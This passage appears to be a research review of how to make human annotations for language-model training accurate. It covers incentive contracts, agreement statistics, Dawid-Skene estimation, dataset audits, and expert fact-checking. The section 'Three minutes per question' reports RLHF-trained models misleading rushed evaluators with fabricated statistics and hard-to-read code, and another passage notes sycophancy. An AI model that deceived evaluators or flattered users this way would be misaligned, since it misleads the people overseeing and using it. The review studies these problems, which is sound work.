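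*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes the simpler contract. The company announces base pay, a bonus and a test on n items with known answers, which it hides among the ordinary items. The annotator then chooses how much effort to put in. The company can't see her effort, so it estimates it from her answers to the hidden items and pays the bonus if the estimate passes the test.

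The model assumes that the annotator understands the contract and chooses the level of effort that suits her best. Each further bit of care is harder for her than the last, she dislikes risky pay, and she will turn the job down if she has a better option. The company gains less and less from each improvement in quality.

Suppose she is right on 95% of the items she checks and 50% of those she guesses. If she skips one check in five, her expected score falls only from 95% to 86%. Her chance of getting the bonus is then:

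| Hidden items | Pass mark | Checks everything | Skips one in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | 99.7% | 86% |
| 20 | 90% | 92% | 45% |
| 100 | 80% | Over 99.9% | 96% |
| 100 | 90% | 99% | 16% |

Suppose the 20 hidden items are part of a batch of 200 pairs, each of which takes ten minutes to check. Skipping one in five saves her 6.7 hours. At the 80% pass mark, the bonus would have to be worth about 49 hours' pay to make skipping unprofitable, which is more than the 33 hours the whole batch takes. At the 90% mark, 14 hours' pay is enough, but about 8% of fully careful annotators miss the bonus through bad luck. Annotators dislike risk, so the company has to compensate them for it.

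The table also shows that adding hidden items doesn't help if the pass mark is too low. With an 80% mark, the annotator who skips checks is more likely to pass with 100 items than with 20. To catch her, the company has to move the mark closer to a careful annotator's score, and she can then adjust her effort again.

Both papers measure how far the company falls short of what it could achieve if it could observe and dictate effort. With a pass-or-fail bonus, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of hidden items, so going from 25 to 100 items cuts it by a factor of about 2.4. Earlier theory gave a much faster, exponential rate, but it limited annotators to a few fixed levels of effort. When effort can vary continuously, an annotator can cut back slightly and still have a good chance of passing.

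Liu, Wang and colleagues also study linear pay, which rises steadily with the monitored score. Its shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so checking four times as many items cuts it to a quarter. They prove that no contract's shortfall shrinks at a faster rate, but the rates alone don't establish which contract is cheaper with 25 items.

For factual labels, how annotators are monitored matters at least as much as how their bonus is structured. Liu, Wang and colleagues treat preference as a matter of taste, so they propose checking whether annotators are consistent with themselves. An annotator who accepts the same false date twice would pass that check. Items with known answers suit factual labels better, because an independent source can supply the answers.

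Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend using a few tens to a hundred such items, with clear answers and the same format as the rest. They select the pairs on which a reward model is most certain, and suggest that experts filter the result. Selecting pairs this way is risky for factual accuracy, since the reward model's score in *RM-Bench* barely changed when a word was wrong. Inserting one error into a good answer, as the *MM-RLHF* annotators did to break ties, produces an item that looks ordinary and has a known answer.

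Liu, Cai and colleagues tested the disguised items with 90 people on Prolific, a recruitment site. These items separated better annotators from worse ones more clearly than obvious attention checks such as "Please select the first option". This is a good reason to disguise the items, but it does not show that a bonus makes people more careful. Even if a bonus increases effort, it does not give annotators knowledge they lack. If an annotator could not establish the right dosage with a day of searching, paying her to try harder will mostly raise the cost.

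### Users as unpaid annotators

Chatbot users provide preference labels for free when a developer shows them two answers and asks which is better. Cai and Li (2025) argue in *Users as Annotators* that users are the best judges of answers to their own prompts, which may cover subjects that hired annotators don't know. But users have little reason to choose carefully, and because a developer can't control what they ask, it can't use known-answer items to check their care.

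Cai and Li propose generating the two answers with different models, one stronger than the other. Let μ be the probability that a fully attentive user prefers the stronger model's answer, and let η be a user's attentiveness, from 0 for coin-flipping to 1 for full attention. Then

P(user picks the stronger model) = ½ + η(μ − ½)

Suppose a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 70% of the time (μ = 0.7). A half-attentive user then picks it 60% of the time, and a user who answers at random picks it 50% of the time. An algorithm estimates each user's attentiveness, η, from their history, and the developer keeps only the labels from attentive users.

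The main analysis assumes that μ is known and the same for everyone. Without some information about μ, the method can't distinguish a fully attentive user with μ = 0.6 from a barely attentive one with η = 0.2 and μ = 1, since both pick the stronger model 60% of the time. Cai and Li suggest estimating μ from a few tens of prompts labelled by engineers or language experts.

However, if the stronger model also writes better, a user who always picks the more polished answer will look attentive without having checked its accuracy. Users are also good judges of only some answers. Someone who asks a chatbot to rewrite her email can judge the result, but someone who asks when Teixeira became a citizen probably doesn't know the date. User labels are most useful for facts when the user can test the answer, for example by running the code it contains.

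### Working conditions and AI use

When annotators are paid per task, they earn less per hour on difficult items. Suppose a pair of answers contains 20 claims and each takes three minutes to check, as in the Japanese dataset of Niwa and colleagues. If the platform pays for 40 minutes, a thorough annotator works the last 20 minutes unpaid. An annotator who stops after 40 minutes leaves a third of the claims unchecked, and if the pair has a single false claim, she has a one in three chance of not reaching it.

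This effect is calculated rather than measured, but similar problems occur. When Anthropic's crowdworkers told researchers that one type of model was slower to talk to, the researchers raised their pay. The researchers also found it easier to encourage very high-quality work on Upwork, where they could easily pay by the hour, though Mechanical Turk workers produced data much faster.

Annotators give mixed accounts of the work. OpenAI surveyed its InstructGPT annotators anonymously, and 17 of the 19 who replied felt the pay was fair, while six found the work repetitive. But about half the team did not reply, and unhappy annotators may have been less likely to do so. Liu, Cai and colleagues quote a Reddit user who claimed to have earned almost $2,000 on the annotation platform Outlier and complained that others there "tried to cheat and scam the system". This single account does not show how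 common cheating is.

Companies describe their policies more than the results. According to the HelpSteer3-Preference paper, Scale AI sets pay by skill, project and local living costs, and Translated pays at least the local minimum wage. Wang and colleagues also state that both vendors took several measures to stop annotators from using language models, but do not report how many used them anyway.

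There is less evidence about the effect on accuracy. *Cicero* reports timing data showing that many workers rushed through the training and the tasks, and it found many discussions ineffective. This links haste with poor work, but it does not compare the same task under shorter and longer time limits.

Annotators may also get questions outside their field. The HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines let them flag a task that needs coding or another language, but not one on a subject they don't know well enough to judge. Annotators paid per task then have an incentive to guess. A developer could add that option and pay for the time spent reading the item, so that annotators don't lose money by admitting they can't judge it.

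Annotators may also take a shortcut by asking a chatbot. If several do this, their labels may agree because they consulted the same model, which will make its mistakes look well supported. The chatbot may also be biased towards certain answers. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own responses and those of models trained to respond similarly.

An annotator's written explanation used to be some evidence that they had thought about the answer, but a chatbot can now produce one in seconds. A developer can instead ask annotators to cite the page and passage that support each label. Annotators could get these citations from a chatbot too, but a reviewer can open the page and check whether the passage is there and supports the label.

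## Measuring how often the labels are right

A reviewer can check one label by opening the cited page. The developer also needs to know the label accuracy of the whole dataset, or the share of its labels that match the truth. Many projects instead report agreement between annotators, because measuring it requires only a second label for some of the items. But annotators can agree and still be wrong, as with the false date in Glover Teixeira's biography.

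### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two annotators check the same 100 claims, and each marks 90 as true and 10 as false. They give the same verdict on 86 claims, which sounds good. But if each had scattered the ten "false" marks at random, they would still have agreed on about 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the claims. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the annotators achieved:

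κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.22

Kappa is low here because the annotators agreed on 83 "true" labels but only three "false" labels. Of the ten claims that one annotator labeled false, the other labeled seven true.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two annotators who judged the same items, and Fleiss's kappa does this for three or more labels per item. Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing labels, so it suits a large pool in which each person labels a different part of the dataset. It can also be used with ordered scales, such as accuracy ratings from 1 to 5, where a 4 and a 5 should count as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 5. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) used alpha for summaries that people had rated on such a scale. Crowdworkers gave identical scores more often than experts did (65.6%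 of comparisons against 60.4%), but their alpha was lower (0.50 against 0.58). This can happen when scores cluster in one part of the scale, because more of the matches are then due to chance, which alpha corrects for.

Gwet's AC1 is an alternative to kappa for cases where one label is rare, as "false" often is. It has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement as 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of items that get one of the two labels. In the example, that is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so AC1 is (0.86 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18), or about 0.83, while kappa for the same 200 verdicts is 0.22. A reader therefore can't compare the AC1 of 0.64 for factual errors in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* with a kappa from another project.

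AC1 is less sensitive than kappa to how rare errors are, but it can be high even when annotators seldom flag the same claims. Developers of factual datasets should also publish the raw counts of claims that both annotators, only one annotator, and neither annotator called false.

### From agreement to accuracy

Agreement can say something about accuracy if we make some assumptions. Suppose there are two possible labels, each annotator is right with probability a, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

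P(agree) = a² + (1 − a)²

Solving for accuracy gives a = ½(1 + √(2P − 1)), where P is the agreement rate. The screened annotators for InstructGPT agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If they had been judging facts and their errors had been independent, that rate would imply an accuracy of about 84%. Annotators who were 99% accurate would agree about 98% of the time.

The equation has a second solution, an accuracy of 16%. To choose between the two, the developer has to assume that annotators do better than chance, or check some labels. The estimate is rough for small samples. If annotators agree on 73 of 100 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for agreement runs from about 64% to 82%, which corresponds to an accuracy of 77% to 90%.

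When two people differ in accuracy, the formula for how often they agree becomes ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), where a and b are their accuracies. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers about 63% of the time. On a factual task, that rate would mean the workers were right 63% of the time if the researchers were always right, or about 75% of the time if both groups were equally accurate.

The formula overestimates accuracy when annotators make the same errors. Suppose the false answer is more polished in a fifth of pairs, and both annotators always choose it in those pairs. On the remaining pairs, each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent. They agree on about 86% of all pairs, which the formula converts to 92% accuracy, but their true accuracy is 72%.

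Something similar seems to have happened when Nahum and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether texts were consistent with a source passage. Three workers judged each of 400 texts, and pairs of workers agreed 60.5% of the time. The formula would give an accuracy of 73%, but their majority verdicts were close to random when compared with the reference labels. Of the texts that all three workers called consistent, 38% were inconsistent according to both the original dataset and the reference labels. Fleiss's kappa was only 0.07, which suggests that the workers agreed largely because they tended to answer "consistent".

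The agreement rate between two annotators limits their average accuracy, even if they make the same errors. When they disagree on a two-way factual label, exactly one of them is right. If they agree 73% of the time, their average accuracy therefore can't exceed 73% plus half of the remaining 27%, or 86.5%. It could be as low as 13.5% if they are wrong whenever they agree.

### Known-answer items

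A more direct method is to count annotators' mistakes on known-answer items, such as those hidden in a batch to decide bonuses. An annotator with an error rate of e gets n such items right in a row with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that her error rate is below 1%, the developer needs enough items that someone with a 1% error rate would have at most a 5% chance of a perfect score:

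0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

That means 299 straight correct answers. A useful shortcut is that after n answers without a mistake, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n. A single mistake makes the test much longer:

| Error rate to rule out | Items needed with no mistakes | Items needed with one mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
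| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 4,740 |

At three minutes per claim, 299 items take one annotator about 15 hours. If each item is a pair of long answers that takes an hour to check, the total is 299 hours. Even a very good annotator is likely to fail, since someone with an error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of getting all 299 right.

Testing the pool as a whole is usually more practical than testing each annotator separately. Fifty annotators could each label six items, which would measure their average error rate in a fiftieth of the time each person would need to label all 300. But six items are too few to judge any one annotator reliably, and the average can be good even if a few annotators are careless.

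The mix of true and false claims in the test matters as much as the number of claims. If 10% of the claims are false, an annotator who marks everything true scores 90%. The developer should therefore count missed errors and false alarms separately. Showing that an annotator misses fewer than 1% of false claims takes 299 false claims, mixed with true ones so that she can't assume every claim is false.

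The items also have to be as hard as the real work. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* tested annotators' attention with outputs written for a different prompt, and annotators gave these lower scores more than 97% of the time. They could notice that an output was off topic without knowing whether its claims were true. In the paper's second experiment, crowdworkers still reported fewer factual errors than the researchers found by carefully checking a sample of 300 outputs.

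The answer key needs checking too. If 1% of its answers are wrong, a perfect annotator will appear to make about three mistakes in 299 items, so a published dataset is a poor source of known answers unless someone has rechecked each one.

To validate their Japanese dataset, Niwa and colleagues had two more annotators relabel 50 of the 1,913 claims. All three sets of labels agreed on 94% of the factual verdicts. However, the new annotators were given the passage used for the original judgment, so they could catch a misreading of it but would probably not find a better source that contradicted it. The sample is also small, so three disagreements in 50 are compatible with a disagreement rate anywhere from about 1% to 17%.

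### Estimating accuracy from overlapping labels

Known-answer items are expensive, so developers often try to estimate each annotator's accuracy from the ordinary labels. The standard method comes from a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene. It needs several annotators whose items overlap, but no answer key:

1. Guess the right label for each item, usually from the majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true and calculate how often each annotator is right.
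3. Guess the labels again, giving more weight to the more accurate annotators.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

The guesses are probabilities, so when annotators are split on an item, it counts partly towards each label. The full method also estimates a separate error rate for each true label, which distinguishes an annotator who misses false claims from one who flags true claims.

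Suppose an annotator who is right 90% of the time says B, while two who are each right 60% of the time say A. A majority vote would choose A. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, the method gives B a weight of 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 and A a weight of 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036, so it favours B by four to one.

It may seem odd that accuracy can be estimated without knowing any answers. The information comes from the pattern of agreement. Rearranging the formula for two annotators with different accuracies gives

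2P₁₂ − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

where P₁₂ is how often annotators 1 and 2 agree. Three annotators form three such pairs, which gives three equations for three unknown accuracies. In the example, the careful annotator agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, and they agree with each other 52% of the time. The only accuracies above one half that fit these numbers are 90%, 60% and 60%.

This works only if the annotators' errors are independent once we know the true label. Suppose the two weaker annotators start asking the same chatbot. They are still right 60% of the time, and each still agrees with the careful annotator on 58% of items, but they now agree with each other on 95%. Solving the same equations now gives an estimated accuracy of about 97% for each chatbot user and 58% for the careful annotator, so Dawid-Skene would give the most weight to the two worst annotators.

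Less dramatic problems can also distort the estimates. If two annotators share only a dozen items, their agreement rate is mostly noise. A single accuracy figure for an annotator who knows medicine but not football is wrong for both subjects. Items also differ in difficulty, and several annotators may independently get the same hard item wrong.

Known-answer items help to detect these failures. The developer can keep the method from changing their labels, but a few dozen such items will have little influence among thousands of others. The developer can also compare each annotator's estimated accuracy with her score on the known-answer items. If Dawid-Skene estimates her accuracy at 97% but she gets only 60% of those items right, she probably shares her errors with other annotators.

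### Audits of existing datasets

An audit of a finished dataset has to compare the labels with some standard. Besides Nahum and colleagues, three recent groups have tried different ones. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) used reward models. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used software that looks for suspect labels, and *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared annotators with themselves.

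| Audit | Labels | What stood in for the truth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nahum and colleagues | Factual consistency with a source passage | The original label if AI judges agreed with it, otherwise two researchers' verdict | 6% to 21% wrong, depending on the dataset |
| Yeh and colleagues | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Votes of eight reward models | At most three models agreed with 26% of labels |
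| Pan and colleagues | Mostly general quality and safety | Flags from the Cleanlab software | 1% to 48% flagged, depending on the dataset |
| Ghafouri and colleagues | How harmful a prompt is | Each annotator's consistency | Removing inconsistent annotators flipped 18.6% of majority verdicts |

Only the first audit is mainly about facts, and even there annotators were given the source passage and didn't have to search. In one error it found, the passage called Hillary Clinton the Democratic nominee for president in 2016. The text to be judged said "She is the nominee in 2016", but the original label was "inconsistent".

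Nahum and colleagues took 160 items from each of four datasets, which covered news summaries, dialogue, fact verification and paraphrases. They had GPT-4 and PaLM2 judge each item, using four differently worded prompts per model. The models' combined verdict differed from the original label on 18% to 39% of items, depending on the dataset. Two of the researchers then judged the disputed items without seeing either label. The published percentages imply that the original label was wrong in a little under half of the disputes. When the models were more than 95% confident, the original label was wrong in over two-thirds.

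Nobody rechecked the items on which the AI judges agreed with the original label, so the error rates omit any mistakes they shared. This also favours the AI judges in the comparison with crowdworkers, because the judges count as correct on every item that nobody rechecked. But the lack of rechecking can't explain the workers' kappa of 0.07, which doesn't depend on the reference labels.

The crowdworkers needed only 50 approved tasks and a 97% approval rate to take part, and the researchers rejected 49% of the submissions, often because the explanation was meaningless or copied. Trained workers might do much better. The AI judges are several generations old, so the comparison is a poor guide to what current models can do.

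The two researchers also missed errors. They agreed on 76% of items at first and 93% after discussing their differences, and kappa rose from 0.49 to 0.85. Of the verdicts they changed, 69% went from consistent to inconsistent, typically because one researcher had found a problem the other had overlooked. The 93% shouldn't go into the accuracy formula, because the two verdicts are no longer independent after a discussion.

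Yeh and colleagues audited the Anthropic dataset by counting, for each pair of answers, how many of eight highly ranked reward models preferred the annotator's choice. No model agreed with the annotator on 7% of pairs, and between one and three agreed on another 19%. But reward models also learn from preference labels, and eight models with similar training data can share a bias. The researchers therefore asked three people to examine 160 of the pairs, and allowed them to call both answers good or both bad.

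Some of the original labels were clearly wrong. When a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, the annotator preferred an answer that suggested asking the dog over one that recommended a bed and toys. When no reward model agreed with the label and most of the three people also rejected it, the researchers attributed 64% of cases to mislabelling. When the three people disagreed with one another, the researchers attributed only 2% of cases to mislabelling and most of the rest to taste, different criteria or different thresholds. The 26% is therefore not an error rate. It is also almost no use for judging factual accuracy, because the only category that covers accuracy combines misinformation with irrelevant answers.

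Cleanlab, which Pan and colleagues used, compares each label with a model's prediction and flags labels that the model confidently contradicts. The flagged shares were:

| Dataset | Source of labels | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's dataset) | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

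Pan and colleagues' figure of 39% for Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset is well above the 26% from the reward models, so the two methods can't both be measuring its error rate. The gap may partly be because Pan and colleagues work with single answers rather than pairs. A decent answer that lost to a slightly better one can then look mislabelled, which would inflate the figures for HH-RLHF and SHP, the two datasets made up of comparisons.

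A low figure doesn't necessarily mean the labels are right either. If annotators regularly prefer polished answers with false claims, a model trained on their labels will learn to predict that choice. The software may then accept the wrong labels and flag the few from people who checked the claims. The audit also doesn't directly measure factual accuracy, because the experiments by Pan and colleagues use HelpSteer's helpfulness score rather than its separate correctness rating.

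Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who gave different ratings to similar prompts. In PluriHarms, a dataset of prompts rated for harmfulness from 0 to 100, an annotator's ratings of two similar prompts differed by at least 15 points in 36% of comparisons. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help with disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of it. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings that were 13 points higher on average, so removing inconsistent annotators raised the average rating as well as reducing noise.

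That doesn't show the new verdicts are right, because there was no outside standard to check them against. An annotator who gives every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent, whether or not the ratings are accurate. Some of the link between consistency and high ratings could also exist because people who rate near the top of the scale have less room to vary.

Repeated items are more informative for facts, because a claim can't be both true and false on the same date. An annotator who changes her verdict on a claim must have been wrong at least once. If she does this on 10% of repeated claims, then by the previous formula her average accuracy across both rounds is at most 95%.

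## Why crowdworkers and experts miss factual errors

A changed verdict shows that an annotator made a mistake, but not why. She may have trusted a confidently worded claim, run out of time, or searched carefully and still missed the relevant paper. The developer needs to know which, because each cause needs a different remedy.

### Confident and agreeable answers

The second experiment in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* tested how an answer's tone affects the errors people find in it. Five language models wrote 1,500 outputs, some with no instruction about style and others with a hidden instruction to sound cautious, assertive, simple or complex. One group of crowdworkers scored the outputs for overall quality. A second group marked errors, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, and a third rated how assertive and complex the writing was.

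An instruction about tone can also change how many errors a model makes. The researchers therefore checked 300 outputs for each error type themselves, as an estimate of the true rate. After they excluded refusals, the shares of outputs with a factual error were:

| Style | Crowdworkers | Researchers | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 16.1 |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 5.4 |
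| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 22.3 |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 19.9 |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 14.3 |

Crowdworkers marked errors in cautious answers about three times as often as in assertive ones, although the researchers found only half as many errors in the cautious answers. Even if every mark was correct, the crowdworkers caught no more than about 9% of the errors in assertive answers. Complex language had no clear effect on their marks.

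The undercount is too large to be chance, but the effect of tone is less certain. The percentages fit a sample of about 60 outputs per style, so the 24.6% is probably 14 outputs out of 57 and the 12.5% is 6 out of 48. By a rough calculation, the undercount is 17 points larger for assertive answers than for cautious ones, give or take 15. The six-point difference between assertive answers and those with no instruction could easily be chance.

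The instructions changed the content of the answers as well as their tone. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model given the cautious instruction answered that it didn't know much about the drink and described ordinary gin instead. With the assertive instruction, the same model gave a recipe. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. A cleaner test would keep every claim the same and change only the tone.

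Voting may explain part of the undercount. In the first experiment, the researchers took the most common of four verdicts on each output and averaged ties, and the second used a similar method. If each crowdworker catches an error 30% of the time, at least three of the four will catch it 8% of the time, and exactly two will catch it 26% of the time, a tie that counts as half an error. The combined labels would then record about 22% of errors, although at least one crowdworker would catch 76% of them. The labels actually recorded at most 21% of errors in answers with no instruction. This is another reason to let one sourced objection outweigh a vote.

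Answers rated more assertive also got higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. But raters judged how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was, so the rating partly measured whether the answer had convinced them. Better answers may also sound more confident.

An answer can also win trust by agreeing with the reader, which researchers call sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues (2023), cited in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that optimising a model for people's preferences can make it less truthful and more sycophantic. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) notes that Sharma and colleagues used natural prompts in their main experiments but told the model to deceive in their tests with people. Those tests are evidence that people can fall for such answers, but they don't measure how often people would meet one in normal use.

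Sycophancy is probably a bigger problem when users label answers to their own prompts. A user who states a false belief in her question may prefer an answer that repeats it. A hired annotator would have the same bias only if she shared the belief.

### Three minutes per question

Even an annotator who distrusts confident prose needs time to check it. Wen and colleagues gave people very little time, and compared how well they judged a model's answers from before and after reinforcement learning.

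The reading task used 35 people recruited through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. Each person saw a question about a story, two possible answers, and a model's choice with an argument for it. They could consult the story but had only three minutes. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, so finishing one would have meant reading more than 1,200 words a minute. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on tests they wrote.

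Both tasks had answers that the researchers could score against. Between three and five people without a time limit had settled the answer to each reading question, and each programming problem came with an average of 34 tests. The models trained on three kinds of reward:

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted | All verdicts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
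| Reading, reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

In all three set-ups, people approved more of the model's answers after training (by 6 to 14 percentage points), but the model's accuracy barely improved. In the first set-up, people ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on a question with two options, compared with 50% for random guessing.

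Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain this. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task before and after the model was trained, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. They also had an incentive to be careful on the reading task, where they earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. They never judged the same question twice and didn't know which version of the model had written the answer.

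Adding evaluators and taking their majority vote would have led them to accept more wrong answers. If three independent evaluators each accept a wrong answer 65.1% of the time, their majority accepts it 72% of the time.

The trained model was better at making a wrong answer look researched. In one case, it wrote that redirecting money to open-access journals would increase publishers' funds, and supported this with quotations full of economic figures. Wen and colleagues report that it had fabricated the statistical evidence. An evaluator agreed with the answer and cited the statistics as a reason. Anthropic's crowdworkers made a similar mistake when they preferred answers with dead web addresses. Quotations and links can make an answer seem already checked, even though they need checking themselves.

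Programs, by contrast, became harder to judge because their code became harder to follow. In one example, the untrained model's program was wrong but clearly organised, so the evaluators easily found the faulty part. The trained model's program used nested loops that were hard to follow, so they relied on their own tests, and it passed all of them. On the full set of tests, it passed only 26.8%, while the untrained model's program, which they had rejected, passed 58.3%.

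### Was ordinary training to blame?

Wen and colleagues say they used a standard training process and that the misleading answers were an unintended result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and disagree. During training on the reading task, the software cut each story to its first few hundred tokens. By GPT-4o's estimate, this left 86% to 88% of the questions without enough information to answer them. The reward model did not receive the story at all, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text.

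The original researchers defend both choices in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They argue that popular training software commonly cuts long texts, and that hiding the story from the reward model imitates people who don't have time to check a long document. The second argument is weaker, because people in a hurry can still look up part of a document. Chandna and colleagues also note that the original paper mentions neither choice.

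They then repeated the training for the set-up based on Chatbot Arena votes, this time showing both models the story. They also replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they hid the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the improvement. But even with the story hidden, accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose, so missing text alone doesn't explain the original pattern.

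Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests with people or rerun the other two set-ups. Their critique therefore weakens the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading, but the finding that evaluators with three minutes accepted most of the wrong answers they saw still stands, because the evaluators had the full text of the story even though the models didn't.

Another experiment by Wen and colleagues supports the idea that flawed rewards were the problem. They trained models with the true answers or the full set of tests as the reward, and had people judge the results on 160 questions. The models became more accurate, and people's acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than with the flawed rewards.

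The study tested only one time limit for each task, so it provides little evidence about how much time would be enough. Its models were also small, with about seven billion parameters. The rerun suggests that a stronger model has more to gain from being right, but its remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. The 65.1% figure illustrates the risk of rushed checking, but someone building a dataset today can't use it to predict their own error rate.

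### Experts working alone

Specialists with more time can still miss many factual errors, though they should do better than crowdworkers. In *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), PhD students checked long research reports written by AI systems that search the web. The students worked in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management. Each had published at least one peer-reviewed paper as first author in the area they checked.

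The study gave the students several advantages. Each wrote six research questions in their own specialty, then chose the three resulting reports they felt most confident checking. They earned about $30 an hour on average and knew that full payment depended on passing a hidden test. The researchers picked about 40 claims per report, favouring those that were important to the argument or that an AI checker had flagged as doubtful.

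Students marked each sentence as supported, inconclusive or contradictory. If any part of a sentence lacked support, the whole sentence counted as unsupported. The students had to consider the wider scientific literature, because a report can correctly cite a paper that later work has overturned.

The hidden test had 143 claims. The researchers made 120 of them by altering real sentences from the reports, and they manually verified each error. One alteration swapped the findings of two cited papers. Another changed the share of soil bacteria with an antibiotic resistance gene from about one in 1,000 to one in 300. A third changed persistence from one of several factors in language learners' listening scores to the "primary factor". The other 23 claims were narrow, cited statements that an AI system and a person had both checked against the citation.

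Working alone, the students got 60.8% of the hidden claims right, despite reporting high confidence. One reason may be the amount of searching required. Huang and colleagues found in a pilot that a single difficult claim could take hours, but the project used a little over 400 hours of expert time for 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim across all rounds of checking. These specialists might have scored higher with more time.

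The pilot also suggests that expertise is narrower than a job title implies. An annotator who specialised in training language models with reinforcement learning was slower and made more errors on a report about models that retrieve documents, as was a retrieval specialist on a report about reinforcement learning. Senior researchers, such as faculty, were often less familiar with fine details than PhD students. A second annotator from a slightly different specialty often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without making the labels more accurate. Annotators' attention also declined over long sessions.

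### Settling disputes raised by AI

Huang and colleagues then had the students act as judges in a procedure they call Audit-then-Score:

1. An AI checker gives a verdict and its reasons for every claim.
2. If the verdict differs from the current label, the checker's evidence goes to the expert.
3. The expert compares it with the reasons for the current label, and changes the label only if the new evidence is stronger.
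4. The accepted changes become a new version of the dataset, which the researchers use to score the checker.

The students knew that both they and the checker could be wrong, but not how good each checker was. There were three rounds of this after the unaided round:

| Round | AI checker | Hidden claims labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | None | 87 of 143 (60.8%) |
| First audit | SmolAgents, using GPT-4.1 | 115 of 143 (80.4%) |
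| Second audit | DeepFact-Eval, using GPT-4.1 | 122 of 143 (85.3%) |
| Third audit | DeepFact-Eval, using GPT-5 | 130 of 143 (90.9%) |

The published breakdown for the first audit shows where the improvement came from. The students had initially mislabelled 56 claims. The AI checker was right about 40 of these, and the students accepted its correction on 32. The checker was wrong about 23 claims that the students had labelled correctly, and they adopted its error on only four. The checker alone would have scored about 73%, so the students did better than they would have by copying it.

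The students and the checker both made the other 16 mistakes, and none were corrected in that round. Shared mistakes like these don't raise a dispute, so a developer should also send some undisputed claims to a different expert.

Huang and colleagues also used the recorded decisions to estimate the final accuracy if the students had reviewed fewer disputes. Reviewing a random three-quarters of them in each round would have given 89.5%, compared with 76.2% for a random quarter. A stricter rule, which required an AI auditor to agree with the expert before a label changed, raised accuracy slightly in the second audit but lowered it from 90.9% to 90.2% in the third.

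### What the 60.8% leaves uncertain

Always answering "unsupported" would have scored 84% on the hidden test, because 120 of its 143 claims were unsupported. Huang and colleagues planned this imbalance, aiming for four unsupported claims to every supported one. Only 27% of the other claims in the test set turned out to be unsupported, so the same rule would do badly on them. The hidden test therefore doesn't show that the students were worse than this rule at ordinary checking.

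The students missed between 27% and 47% of the 120 planted errors. The paper gives their overall accuracy but not separate error rates for true and false claims, so the exact figure depends on how many of the 23 supported claims they got right. If they got all 23 right, they caught 64 of the planted errors, or 53%. If they got all 23 wrong, they caught 87, or 73%.

In the first case, a student who recognised every supported claim and caught 53% of the unsupported ones would still be right 87% of the time on the ordinary mix. Accuracy could also be far lower if students often rejected supported claims. It would be a mistake to quote 60.8% as the accuracy of expert labels in general.

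Planted errors may also differ from the ones that AI systems make naturally. Huang and colleagues reduced this problem by basing theirs on mistakes they had seen in real reports. But an editor who plants an error knows what she changed, and an AI checker may be especially good at finding a swapped citation or a missing qualification. The procedure might help less with natural errors when spotting them requires a judgment about conflicting studies.

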